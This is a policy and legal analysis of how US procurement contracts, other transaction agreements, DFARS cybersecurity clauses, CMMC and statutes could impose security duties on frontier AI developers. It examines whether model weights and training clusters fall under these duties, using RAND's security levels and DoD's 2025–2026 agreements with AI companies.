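# Procurement contracts and statutory mandates as legal bases for AI lab security

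## What are the two routes to binding security duties on AI developers?

AI lab security is the protection of advanced AI developers' models, computers, research and staff against theft, sabotage and espionage. In the United States, these companies have mostly decided for themselves how much security to have. The government can make security a legal duty in two main ways. The procurement route is to write security terms into its contracts with the companies it buys from. The other route is a statutory mandate, a law that binds every developer meeting some definition, whether or not the developer sells to the government.

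Pressure to impose security duties through procurement contracts or statutory mandates grew in 2026. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*. In November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to private business judgment. Neither warning settles whether to use contracts or statutes, which cover different companies and different machines within the same company.

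### What a lab has to protect

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on them because theft is so much cheaper than training. A developer pays for data, algorithms and computing power, a reported $78 million worth for GPT-4. A thief needs only the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). These prices are two years old, but theft is still much cheaper than training. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

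Training code and methods are harder to protect than model weights. Weights fill terabytes, so a large transfer might set off an alarm, but an engineer can memorize an architecture. RAND's 2024 study did not cover code, data or architecture. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the know-how, which is held in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and which a short conversation or a glimpsed screen can disclose. It lists 44 ways to attack this know-how. The main remedy it proposes is compartmentalization, so that few people ever know a complete insight.

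A company trains, tests and adjusts its models on development clusters in data centers. RAND distinguished five settings that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public interface through which customers send queries, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. A government customer usually deals with the last two, but the most sensitive models may be in the first three. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect that as AI automates AI research, more of a frontier model's value will come from use inside the company than from customers. Their draft standard also protects a model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a rival could use to imitate the model.

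All of this is only as secure as the accounts with access to it, which belong to employees, contractors and cloud providers' staff. RAND's list of 38 attack routes includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and vendors with access to information, and the experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, describes a reported breach at Anthropic that April, in which an unauthorized group used a third-party contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model in limited release, on the day the release program began. Using a model is less serious than copying its weights, but a security duty limited to the company's own employees would not have covered the contractor's access.

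### RAND's security levels

RAND's report also introduced the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that most of the field now uses to rate security. Each level is defined by the kind of attacker that a system should be able to stop. RAND suggested measures for each level, some of which are existing government standards.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | A government standard among RAND's suggested measures |
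|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | The lowest stage of the federal cybersecurity agency's "zero trust" model |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | NIST SP 800-171, and later CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | FedRAMP High |
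| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/SCI information |

NIST is the federal standards institute, and its SP 800-171 lists measures for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. FedRAMP is the government's approval scheme for cloud services. SP 800-171 is one entry in a long list for SL3, which also includes dedicated devices to hold the weights, interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, an insider threat program and attack exercises by an elite outside team. A company can therefore meet SP 800-171 without reaching SL3, so the right-hand column should not be read as a conversion table.

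RAND's definitions are more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely" thwart its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply on the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

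RAND called its suggested measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and companies have relied on that sentence. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) quotes it and adopts RAND's security levels as goals, without the measures. For a model that could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the framework recommends "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with additions against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It recommends level 3 once models have substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once they can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. It adds that the whole field must move to level 4 together. The framework also lets the company judge weaker security adequate, for instance where it matches what others apply to similar models.

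Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the entire industry, but Anthropic declines to commit to it alone. Work on SL5, the top level, has meanwhile moved to outside groups. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program for reaching that level.

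*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts AI companies at roughly SL3 today, which is enough protection against criminals but not against states. This is one writer's estimate, and it fits poorly with the contractor breach described in the same essay, since SL3 is supposed to cover insiders.

### Why a promise is not enough

The levels are not binding, since companies adopt them in their own frameworks, which they can rewrite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that these frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

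There are two explanations for the weakness, and they point to different remedies. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while a good part of the benefit goes to society at large. A customer willing to pay could fix that, and the government could buy SL5 much as it buys armor plate. Anthropic's explanation is that if one careful developer stops to build defenses while its competitors carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. A single contract would not fix that, because it would not bind the companies that did not sign it. Anthropic therefore thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all relevant frontier developers.

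### Consent or definition

A contract binds a company because the company agreed to its terms in exchange for payment from the government. These duties generally last as long as the contract does. A company that dislikes the terms can refuse them and lose the sale.

Much of this involves little negotiation. The Department of Defense (DoD), which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025, takes its standard clauses from the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its procurement rulebook. Several of the security clauses protect controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is government information that is not secret but that law or policy requires contractors to protect. The Pentagon checks that they do so through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department can also step outside ordinary procurement rules and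 sign an other transaction agreement (OTA), in which the two sides largely negotiate the terms, including most security duties.

A statute binds everyone its definition covers from the date it takes effect, whether or not they agree to it, and the government owes them nothing in return. A company can avoid the duties by falling outside the definition or by persuading the legislature to change it, so much depends on how the definition is written. Laws on frontier AI often set their scope with a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which the law covers the developer or the model. Compute is easier to measure than danger, but it is only a proxy, and a capable model trained with less compute can fall below the threshold.

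A procurement contract binds only a developer that agrees to it, as the Pentagon's recent dealings show. In 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. Early in 2026 it fell out with one of its suppliers, Anthropic, over limits on military use of the company's models, and in May it announced agreements with eight companies that left Anthropic out, as Vincent (2026) recounts in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Whatever security terms those agreements contain, they do not bind Anthropic, although its model weights are still worth stealing. A statutory mandate with a suitable definition of covered developers would apply to Anthropic regardless of the dispute.

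Because a contract binds only a supplier that agrees to it, a buyer can ask one willing company for things that no legislature would impose on a whole industry, such as guarded facilities or staff with security clearances. Staff vetting is the clearest example. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-tier screening scheme as the strongest version of government clearances that private companies can feasibly run, but they doubt it is strong enough. They write that companies may need the government's help through classified contracts, information sharing or new statutory authority.

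### Laws that work through contracts

In a third arrangement, which many discussions get wrong, a statute orders an agency to put terms into its contracts. The duties come from a law but apply only to suppliers.

The usual vehicle is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that Congress used the fiscal year 2019 version to stop the government from using equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies. For AI security, the main example is Section 1513 of the fiscal year 2026 version. It requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI systems and then to amend DFARS, the defense procurement regulations, or take similar action, so that the framework's practices apply to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. Because Section 1513 instructs only the Pentagon,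 a company takes on new duties only if the Pentagon writes a contract clause and the company signs a contract containing it.

A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Gillibrand proposed in 2026 would have the defense secretary issue regulations for AI contractors that meet conditions that include having deals with the department worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent, those contractors would have to report who has access to their model weights and notify the department of a theft within 72 hours of discovering it. The duty would rest on a regulation instead of a negotiated term, which brings it closer to an ordinary mandate, but it would still apply only to companies that sell to the department.

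One way to classify such cases is to ask whether a company could escape the duty by no longer selling to the government. Under both Section 1513 and the Senate bill it could, at least for the future, so both belong with procurement when counting how many companies are bound. But a rule that binds few companies can still impose broad duties on each of them. The Senate bill's list of everyone with access to the weights, for example, concerns the whole firm, not just the part that serves the Pentagon.

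### Four tests for any security duty

Four questions bring out such differences, whatever the rule is called: whom does the duty bind, which systems does it cover, what must the company do, and who checks compliance?

Under a procurement contract, the security duty falls on the company that signed and on any subcontractors to which it must pass the duty through a flow-down clause. Under a statutory mandate, the duty falls on everyone who fits the statute's definition. Cloud providers and staffing firms are awkward cases on both routes because they may control access to a cluster without being the developer or a party to the government's contract.

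A security requirement applies only to the computers, people and facilities inside its system boundary. Suppose a developer installs a model on a classified military network and keeps the same weights on its own research cluster. A duty that covers only the military network protects only one copy. RAND warns that a second, less secure copy leaves the weights open to theft, however thorough the rest of the defense. A narrow boundary can therefore be sensible for protecting the government's information but do almost nothing to protect the weights.

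A company's duties can range from publishing a policy or reporting incidents to installing listed controls or achieving a result such as resistance to state hackers. Each has drawbacks. RAND observes that a very flexible framework can leave a company compliant but insecure, while a very prescriptive one can draw attention away from the company's own weak points. A law that simply required SL4 would also be subject to experts' disagreement about what SL4 takes.

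The company itself, an outside assessor, a government agency or, after something has gone wrong, a court must then decide whether the company has met its security duties. The Senate bill would rely partly on contractors to certify, at least every 90 days, that their reports remained accurate. Even the SL5 draft, written to counter attacks by the strongest states, adapts the government's rules for secret facilities so that the company's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, accredits the building.

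## Which systems do the standard defense cybersecurity clauses protect?

The standard cybersecurity clauses in defense contracts are meant to protect the government's information, and they apply only to contractor computers where that information is present. At an AI lab, they may therefore not apply to most of the machines that hold model weights.

The answer comes mostly from the definitions in *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a clause usually called 7012. DoD's contracting officers put it in every procurement contract except those solely for off-the-shelf products. They currently follow a class deviation, a memo that replaces the published DFARS text until the department withdraws it or rewrites the regulation. The latest, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part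 40* (2026), dates from July and keeps the relevant definitions.

### What clause 7012 protects

The clause protects "covered defense information", which has to meet one condition about its type and another about its connection to the contract.

Information meets the type condition if it is controlled technical information or is covered by the CUI Registry, the National Archives' list of CUI categories. Controlled technical information is technical information that has a military or space application and is subject to restrictions on access, use or release.

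The condition that the information be connected to the contract is looser. Information qualifies if DoD marked it or identified it in the contract and gave it to the contractor. It also qualifies if the contractor collected, developed, received, transmitted, used or stored it in support of performing the contract. An engineer's own test report on a missile part can therefore count, even if DoD has never seen it. Contractors often struggle to tell what counts, and inconsistent marking was among their complaints to DoD in 2026, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026).

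A "covered contractor information system" is an unclassified system that is owned by a contractor, or operated by or for one, and that processes, stores or transmits covered defense information. The words "by or for" extend the definition to rented computers and vendors' machines. The word "unclassified", which a rule in the Federal Register (2016) made explicit, excludes classified networks, which are protected under the National Industrial Security Program. A model on a secret military network is therefore outside 7012.

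Neither definition refers to the company as a whole. An "information system" is a discrete set of resources organized for handling information, and a large company has many such systems.

### What the contractor must do

The contractor must give every covered system "adequate security", which means protection in proportion to the likelihood and consequences of losing the information. Clause 7012 also sets a minimum, which depends on whether the system is part of a service the contractor runs for the government. If it is part of a cloud service run for the government, clause 252.239-7010 sets the security requirements. Other services run for the government must meet the requirements listed elsewhere in the contract. The contractor's own systems must meet at least NIST SP 800-171.

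SP 800-171 is a list of 110 requirements, most of them ordinary good practice. For example, a company must limit access to authorized users, use multifactor authentication, keep audit logs, encrypt controlled information and screen people before giving them access to systems that hold it. A contractor can ask DoD's chief information officer to accept a different but equally effective measure. The clause requires the version of SP 800-171 in effect when DoD invites bids, but a separate deviation holds contractors to Revision 2 instead, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*.

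A contractor that puts covered defense information on an outside company's cloud must make sure the provider meets requirements equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate, one step below FedRAMP High, which RAND lists among its measures for SL4. The provider must also comply with the clause's rules on incident reporting, preserving evidence and giving investigators access. Many AI developers rent their computing power, but the rule applies only to the cloud that holds the covered information, so it does not require a lab to raise the security of the cloud on which it trains.

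When a contractor discovers a cyber incident that affects a covered system or the covered information on it, it must report to DoD within 72 hours. An incident need not involve a confirmed theft, since a potentially adverse effect on the system is enough. The contractor must also:

- look for evidence that someone compromised covered defense information, including on other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached;
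- send any malicious software that it isolates to DoD's Cyber Crime Center;
- keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report;
- give DoD access to further information or equipment for forensic analysis if it asks.

Under the Department of War's deviation, an incident report is not by itself evidence that the company's security was inadequate, so companies have one less reason to withhold reports.

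The reporting duty under 7012 covers only actions "taken through the use of computer networks", so it is a poor fit for an employee who memorizes a training method and takes it to a rival. An attack that stays on a system without covered defense information triggers no report, whatever else the attacker took. Unlike the Senate bill on AI contractors, 7012 does not mention model weights.

The contractor must also pass the clause on, word for word, to any subcontractor whose work will involve covered defense information, even one supplying an ordinary commercial product or service. A staffing firm is therefore bound if its engineers maintain the system holding military records, but not if they maintain only the lab's public service. In the April breach at Anthropic, this requirement would have applied to Anthropic's contractor only if its work had involved covered defense information.

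### CMMC and the pause of July 2026

Clause 7012 sets the requirements, but for years DoD mostly relied on contractors' assurances that they met them. DoD created CMMC to address this. CMMC has three levels based on the sensitivity of the information. The lowest concerns federal contract information (FCI), a broader and less sensitive category than CUI. FCI is any information not meant for the public that the government provides, or that a company generates for it, under a contract for a product or service, except simple payment details.

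| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor in the original plan | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | FCI | 15 basic safeguards | The company, every year | In force |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The company or an approved outside assessor, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | Highly sensitive CUI | SP 800-171 plus 24 stronger requirements from SP 800-172 | DoD's own assessors | Suspended |

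The clause that applies the levels is *252.204-7021 Contractor Compliance With the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Level Requirements* (2025), or 7021. Under the July deviation, a contracting officer may not award a contract unless the company holds the required level for every system that will process, store or transmit FCI or CUI in performing the contract. Each assessment has its own ten-character identifier, and the contracting officer looks up every one. Because a CMMC status applies to a particular system, a press release announcing that a lab "has Level 2" is little evidence that the status covers its training cluster.

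DoD planned to introduce the scheme in phases. Phase 1, which relies on self-assessments, began on November 10, 2025. According to Fox Rothschild's *CMMC Level 2 November Deadline Suspended Indefinitely* (2026), Phase 2 would have added outside assessments for Level 2 a year later, and Phase 3 would have added Level 3 in November 2027. From November 10, 2028, the clause was to appear in every contract that requires a company to handle FCI or CUI on its own systems, except those solely for off-the-shelf products.

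On July 13, 2026, the department paused its certification rollout at Phase 1. The Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed prohibitive costs for small businesses and a shortage of assessors. During the pause, program officials may ask only for self-assessments at Level 1 or Level 2. *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, a client alert from the law firm Schwabe, notes that they may not require outside or government certification. Contracting officers must also remove such requirements from existing contracts.

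More than half of respondents to DoD's request for comments supported the pause. But *CMMC Pause*, the security vendor Hive Systems' account of Federal News Network reporting, points out that many of the costs in the responses were for software licenses, specialized systems and documentation. Those are largely costs of meeting SP 800-171, which contractors have been required to do for years, so suspending the assessments will not remove them. Hive Systems has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between compliance costs and assessment costs is fair.

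Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps in October. According to Hive Systems, the options included better marking of CUI, clearer explanations of which systems need protection and a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had approved none of them by the end of October, and CMMC remains in Phase 1 as of December 2026.

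The pause did not change clause 7012. SP 800-171 still applies to covered systems, DoD can still send its own assessors, and a company that knowingly misstates its compliance still risks a fraud claim.

### Are a commercial model's weights covered?

Suppose a lab trains a general model on public and licensed data, with no government money, and later uses it to perform a defense contract. Whether 7012 protects the weights depends on whether they are covered defense information.

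There is a respectable argument that model weights are covered defense information. The information must be connected to the contract, and a lab that uses the model for the contract "uses" and "stores" the weights in support of performance. This condition does not require the lab to have created the weights for the contract, or DoD to have marked them. The information must also be of a covered type. The clause's examples of technical information include data sets, source code and executable code, and weights are not very different from these. A model that can find flaws in an enemy's software also has an obvious military application.

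The argument fails on the rest of the type condition. Controlled technical information must have a military application and must also be subject to controls on its use or release, of the kind that DoD's distribution statements place on technical documents. A lab's decision to keep its weights secret is not such a control. The CUI Registry adds little support, because CUI is information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses for it. The federal CUI regulation expressly excludes information that a private company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from an agency nor was created for one. The weights of a commercial model fit that exclusion almost exactly.

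The better reading is that a commercial model's weights are not covered defense information, however valuable they are and however much harm a thief could do with them. Under the clause, coverage depends on where information came from and what legal controls apply to it, and the weights don't qualify on either basis.

This would change if, for example, DoD paid the lab to adjust the model on controlled military data. The lab would then have developed the new weights in support of the contract, and the department could restrict their release. Even without such a restriction, the adjusted weights may in effect store CUI, because models can reproduce passages from their training data. A cautious lab would treat them as covered. The original weights would keep their old status.

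A rule restricting the export of certain weights would also strengthen the case that they are a controlled type of information, at least for copies in use on a defense contract, because the CUI Registry has a category for export-controlled information. That argument would still have to overcome the exclusion for a company's own information.

Weights that are not covered information can still be stored on a covered system. Clause 7012 requires adequate security for the whole system, and SP 800-171's access limits and logs make anything stored there harder to steal. These requirements therefore protect the weights only where they share a system with the government's data. Standards written for AI could require protection for the weights themselves, as Congress intended with Section 1513, but clause 7012 and the three CMMC levels do not.

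### Which purchases are exempt?

DoD's instructions exempt purchases from 7012 and 7021 only if they are solely for commercially available off-the-shelf (COTS) items. Both clauses still apply to purchases of other commercial products and services, including the many that the government buys under simplified rules.

Under the government-wide procurement rules, a COTS item is an item of supply that a company sells in substantial quantities on the commercial market and offers to the government without modification. Boxed software clearly fits this definition, but a hosted AI model fits less clearly because access to it looks more like a service than an item of supply. If a lab builds a special version for the military, or the contract also pays for engineers to connect the model to military databases, the purchase is no longer solely for unmodified products.

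Where the exemption applies, the contract omits the clause, including its 72-hour reporting duty. This makes less practical difference than it seems to, because a contract that contains 7012 can still impose few duties if the company never handles covered defense information while performing the contract.

Nontraditional defense contractors are not exempt from the cybersecurity clauses in standard procurement contracts. Such contractors are, roughly, companies that have not recently worked under the full federal cost accounting rules, which describes most AI labs. Section 1826 of the fiscal year 2026 NDAA relieves them of some requirements, mainly on accounting, pricing and the business systems that support them, but these are separate from cybersecurity. The Department of War's deviation came out months after the law, and its directions for using 7012 and 7021 contain the COTS exception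 but none for nontraditional contractors.

### One lab, three systems

Consider a lab with a DoD contract to analyze aircraft maintenance records, some of which are CUI. The lab has three systems:

- an enclave, a small isolated set of servers on which its engineers run the lab's commercial model over the records;
- a serving fleet, thousands of servers that run the same model for the public;
- a training cluster, on which the lab is training the model's successor without government data.

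The enclave is a covered system, and because the lab runs it for its own use in producing reports, it must meet SP 800-171. The contract can also require a Level 2 self-assessment. The lab must screen staff before giving them access and report any intrusion to DoD within 72 hours. If the lab rents the enclave's servers from a cloud provider, the provider must meet the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate. A vendor that works with the records must accept 7012. If the lab instead offered the enclave to Pentagon staff as a cloud service, the separate cloud clause would set the requirements.

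The serving fleet holds the same weights, but 7012 does not apply to it as long as staff keep controlled records off it. If one engineer pastes a controlled maintenance record into the public chatbot, the fleet is processing covered defense information on servers that the lab never prepared for it. Ordinary military use of the public service could also bring the fleet under contract requirements. If officials' questions or the model's answers count as FCI, the contract can require the fleet to meet the 15 basic safeguards of Level 1.

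Neither DFARS 252.204-7012 nor 252.204-7021 applies to the training cluster, which holds what is probably the lab's most valuable asset, its unfinished successor model. If someone copied that model, neither clause would require the lab to tell DoD.

| System | Clause 7012 | CMMC under clause 7021 | Must the lab report stolen weights to DoD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave with CUI | Applies, with SP 800-171 | Level 2 self-assessment, if the contract requires it | Yes, if someone steals them through a network intrusion |
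| Commercial serving fleet | Does not apply unless CUI enters | Level 1 at most, if the fleet handles FCI | No |
| Cluster training the successor | Does not apply | Does not apply | No |

An intrusion that spreads from the enclave is a partial exception. The lab must then check other systems on its network that the intruder may have reached, which could include the training cluster. But the check is meant to find compromised defense information, and DoD gains no general right to inspect how the lab guards its unreleased models.

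The clauses allow the lab to draw its boundary this way. Clause 7012 applies to systems that handle covered information, and 7021 applies to systems that handle FCI or CUI, so a company that keeps the information in one place has to meet the requirements only there. Revision 2 of SP 800-171 expressly allows a company to limit the requirements by isolating the components that handle CUI in a separate security domain. Vendors openly sell such enclaves, and Summit 7's *DFARS 7021*, for example, presents them as an efficient path to compliance. The approach also makes sense for the government, which would otherwise face higher prices or fewer bidders because contractors would have to secure thousands of machines that never handle its data.

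The enclave limits what the standard covers only if it is actually isolated, because SP 800-171 also covers components that protect the enclave, such as the servers that check passwords or collect logs. If the lab uses one sign-in system for the enclave and the training cluster, that system has to meet the standard, and the cluster gets some benefit. A lab can avoid this by giving the enclave its own accounts and security tools. This is good practice because it makes the maintenance records harder to reach for an intruder on the lab's main network, but it also removes the last indirect protection that the contract gave the successor's weights.

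DoD could widen this narrow boundary by adding a contract term that names the lab's weights or its training cluster, if the lab agreed. Clause 7012 allows this because it sets a minimum and leaves other security terms in the contract intact.

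## What security terms do the defense agreements with AI companies carry?

Outsiders cannot tell whether the Department of Defense's (DoD's) agreements with AI companies contain terms protecting model weights and training clusters, because the department has announced the agreements without publishing their texts. They do know the law behind most of the 2025 awards, the general rules for classified work and a few clauses that companies have released.

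### Agreements outside the procurement rules

At least three of DoD's four 2025 awards to AI companies are other transaction agreements (OTAs). US law defines an OTA mostly by exclusion, as an agreement that is not a procurement contract, a grant or a cooperative agreement. NASA first used the form after 1958, and Congress authorized DoD to use it for research in 1989 and for prototypes in the 1990s. According to DoD's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023), an OTA is a legally valid contract that either side can enforce, though the name leads some people to think it is not a contract.

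Two sections of Title 10 of the U.S. Code provide the authority. Section 4021 covers research, for which the company should pay about half the cost where practicable. Section 4022, which DoD used for the AI awards, covers prototypes. The definition of a prototype includes "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes", so trying out an existing chatbot on military paperwork could qualify.

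Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, as section 4022 is titled, a prototype project must also meet one of four conditions:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or a nonprofit research institution participates to a significant extent;
- all the significant participants outside the government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
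- sources other than the federal government pay at least a third of the cost;
- the agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement.

Most AI labs count as nontraditional contractors, so they can usually meet the first condition simply by taking part.

An OTA is exempt from the ordinary procurement regulations, including DFARS, and from the statutes on formal competition and contract disputes. Officials must still use competition as far as practicable, but they can design the process themselves. Laws unrelated to purchasing, such as export controls and criminal law, still apply.

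For a prototype project above $100 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that an OTA is essential to the project's success. DoD must notify Congress in advance only above $500 million, so a $200 million award does not trigger that duty. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, the defense secretary made OTAs a default way to buy software in March 2025.

### How security terms enter an OTA

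The standard cybersecurity clauses, 7012 and 7021, are not automatically included in an OTA because they belong to the procurement regulations. Officials and the company negotiate the terms instead. The guide warns officials against merely copying earlier agreements and allows them to ask companies to propose their own terms.

DoD and a lab could therefore agree to put the weights on dedicated hardware, vet everyone with access to them, or report any theft from a training cluster, all without a change in regulation. They could also omit all of these terms. Congress created OTAs partly to attract companies that dislike government contracting, and the guide encourages officials to minimize burdensome requirements to avoid excluding commercial technology. An official who wants a quick agreement with a sought-after lab has little reason to negotiate over the security of its training cluster.

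Some security terms are not optional, or are nearly so:

- If the work involves classified information, officials must make sure that it follows the National Industrial Security Program, whose rules are in 32 CFR part 117.
- If it involves controlled unclassified information (CUI), they must apply DoD's own instruction on CUI. They "should" also ensure that the company's internal systems comply with SP 800-171, a softer word than the "shall" in the rest of the passage.
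- A separate regulation, 32 CFR part 236, requires cyber incident reporting in every form of agreement, including OTAs, that puts covered defense information on a company's systems.
- Bans that Congress has placed on certain suppliers, including the one on Huawei and ZTE equipment, still apply.

Rules for handling controlled information must also flow down to subcontractors at every level that receive it. Under the guide, officials should consider flow-down for other terms. An OTA's minimum required terms, like those of an ordinary contract, therefore mainly protect government information. Terms covering the lab's own weights appear only if the parties negotiate them.

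For five years, DoD does not have to release proposals, business plans or certain technical information that a company submitted while seeking an OTA, even in response to a freedom of information request. A lab's description of its defenses in a proposal can therefore stay secret. The exemption does not by itself cover the signed agreement, although DoD may have other grounds for withholding it.

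### From prototype to production

A successful prototype can lead to a production award without a new competition if DoD chose the participants competitively and they completed the project. The threshold for success is fairly low. Under the guide, a project can succeed by meeting its main technical goals or agreed measures, or by producing a particularly favorable or unexpected result that justifies production. Officials can also declare one part complete and move it into production while work on the rest continues.

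Other parts of DoD can then make their own production awards based on the same prototype, so a lab that wins one pilot can supply much of the department without bidding against its rivals again. For a production award expected to cost more than $100 million, a senior official must find that the OTA is essential to critical national security objectives and notify the congressional defense committees.

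The security terms can change when a pilot leads to a follow-on award, which may be either another OTA or an ordinary procurement contract. An ordinary contract would bring in clause 7012 and, where it applies, the CMMC clause. DoD would negotiate the terms of another OTA afresh, with more money to offer than it had for the pilot. Officials therefore have a chance to strengthen weak pilot terms, but section 4022 does not require them to.

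### The four awards of 2025

DoD made an award to OpenAI in June 2025 and announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The department and the companies described the awards differently. DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced "contract awards", and Kelly (2025), a Google vice president, wrote of a "$200 million-ceiling contract". Anthropic called its award a two-year prototype other transaction agreement.

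The official notices mostly settle what kind of agreements these are. The Department of Defense describes both Anthropic's and Google's awards as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", and the notice for OpenAI, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, uses the same words. An other transaction agreement is a contract, as Google called it, but it is not a procurement contract and does not carry the standard clauses by default.

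The form of xAI's award is less certain. HigherGov lists a fourth OTA from July 2025 with the next number in the series and the same $200 million value. This is probably the xAI award, but the listed recipient is AIQ Phase LLC, and the record does not name xAI.

The choice of signatory also matters for security because an agreement binds the company that signs it. OpenAI signed through OpenAI Public Sector LLC and Google through Google Public Sector LLC, while Anthropic signed through its main company, Anthropic PBC. If another company in the same group trains the models and holds the weights, the government would need that company's signature, or a term that the subsidiary must pass on to it, to be sure of binding it.

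DoD could spend up to $200 million under each agreement. When it signed with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, it committed $1,999,998 to each, or about one percent of that ceiling. HigherGov's record for OpenAI, last updated in March 2026, shows that the total had grown by one dollar and that the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. Whether a rule based on contract size applies, such as the $100 million threshold in the bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand, could depend on whether it counts the ceiling or the money committed. The amount committed also affects what DoD can expect in return, since $2 million would pay for very little of the protection that RAND describes for SL4.

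The notices give the price, purpose, location and expected completion date, but no security terms. The companies were to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", mostly in the Washington area. OpenAI's examples included health care for service members, data on purchasing programs and cyber defense. Some of that work would probably involve CUI, so DoD should have asked the companies to apply SP 800-171 to the systems that handle it. xAI planned custom models for classified settings, according to Fortune (2025), and the industrial security rules would apply to that work.

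OpenAI also stated that every use must be consistent with its usage policies. This requirement limits what the customer may do with the model but does not oblige OpenAI to protect it.

### The eight agreements of May 2026

In 2026, DoD turned to agreements for classified networks, reaching separate ones with xAI and OpenAI in February. On May 1 it announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Anthropic was not among them after its dispute with the department over limits on military use.

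The companies are to deploy their technology at Impact Levels 6 and 7 on the scale DoD uses to rate cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they hold. Level 6 covers information classified up to secret (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026). Level 7 is a "semi-official" term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

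DoD called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies", but the list mixes model developers with firms better known for chips and cloud computing. Reflection had not publicly released a model when DoD chose it. The eight agreements therefore do not correspond to the eight most valuable sets of model weights. Some may bind the company that hosts a model but not the developer that trained it.

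The only contractual term in the War Department's May 1 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, is that the deployments are "for lawful operational use". The release gives no sums or security terms, and it does not identify the legal form of the agreements, which may be OTAs, modifications of the 2025 awards, ordinary contracts or a mixture.

Congress has had little more information. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to the defense secretary on July 6 that DoD had provided no details of the agreements except that they permit lawful use on classified systems. She asked for the full text of all eight, an explanation of any differences between them and a comparison with the February agreements. Her questions were mainly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the full texts would also show the security terms.

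Companies have released some of the language in these agreements. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause in which the department accepts a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals". Google has confirmed that it has a classified agreement but has not published the details. Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* describes language that lets the government ask Google to change the model's safety settings and filters. These terms govern how the military uses a model, so a company could comply with all of them and still leave the model's weights poorly guarded on its own servers.

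Without the texts, nobody outside the government and the companies can establish:

- whether any agreement mentions model weights or training clusters;
- whether a company must report a theft from its commercial systems;
- whether any vetting extends to staff and contractors who do no classified work;
- whether DoD may inspect systems outside the classified networks;
- whether all eight companies accepted the same duties.

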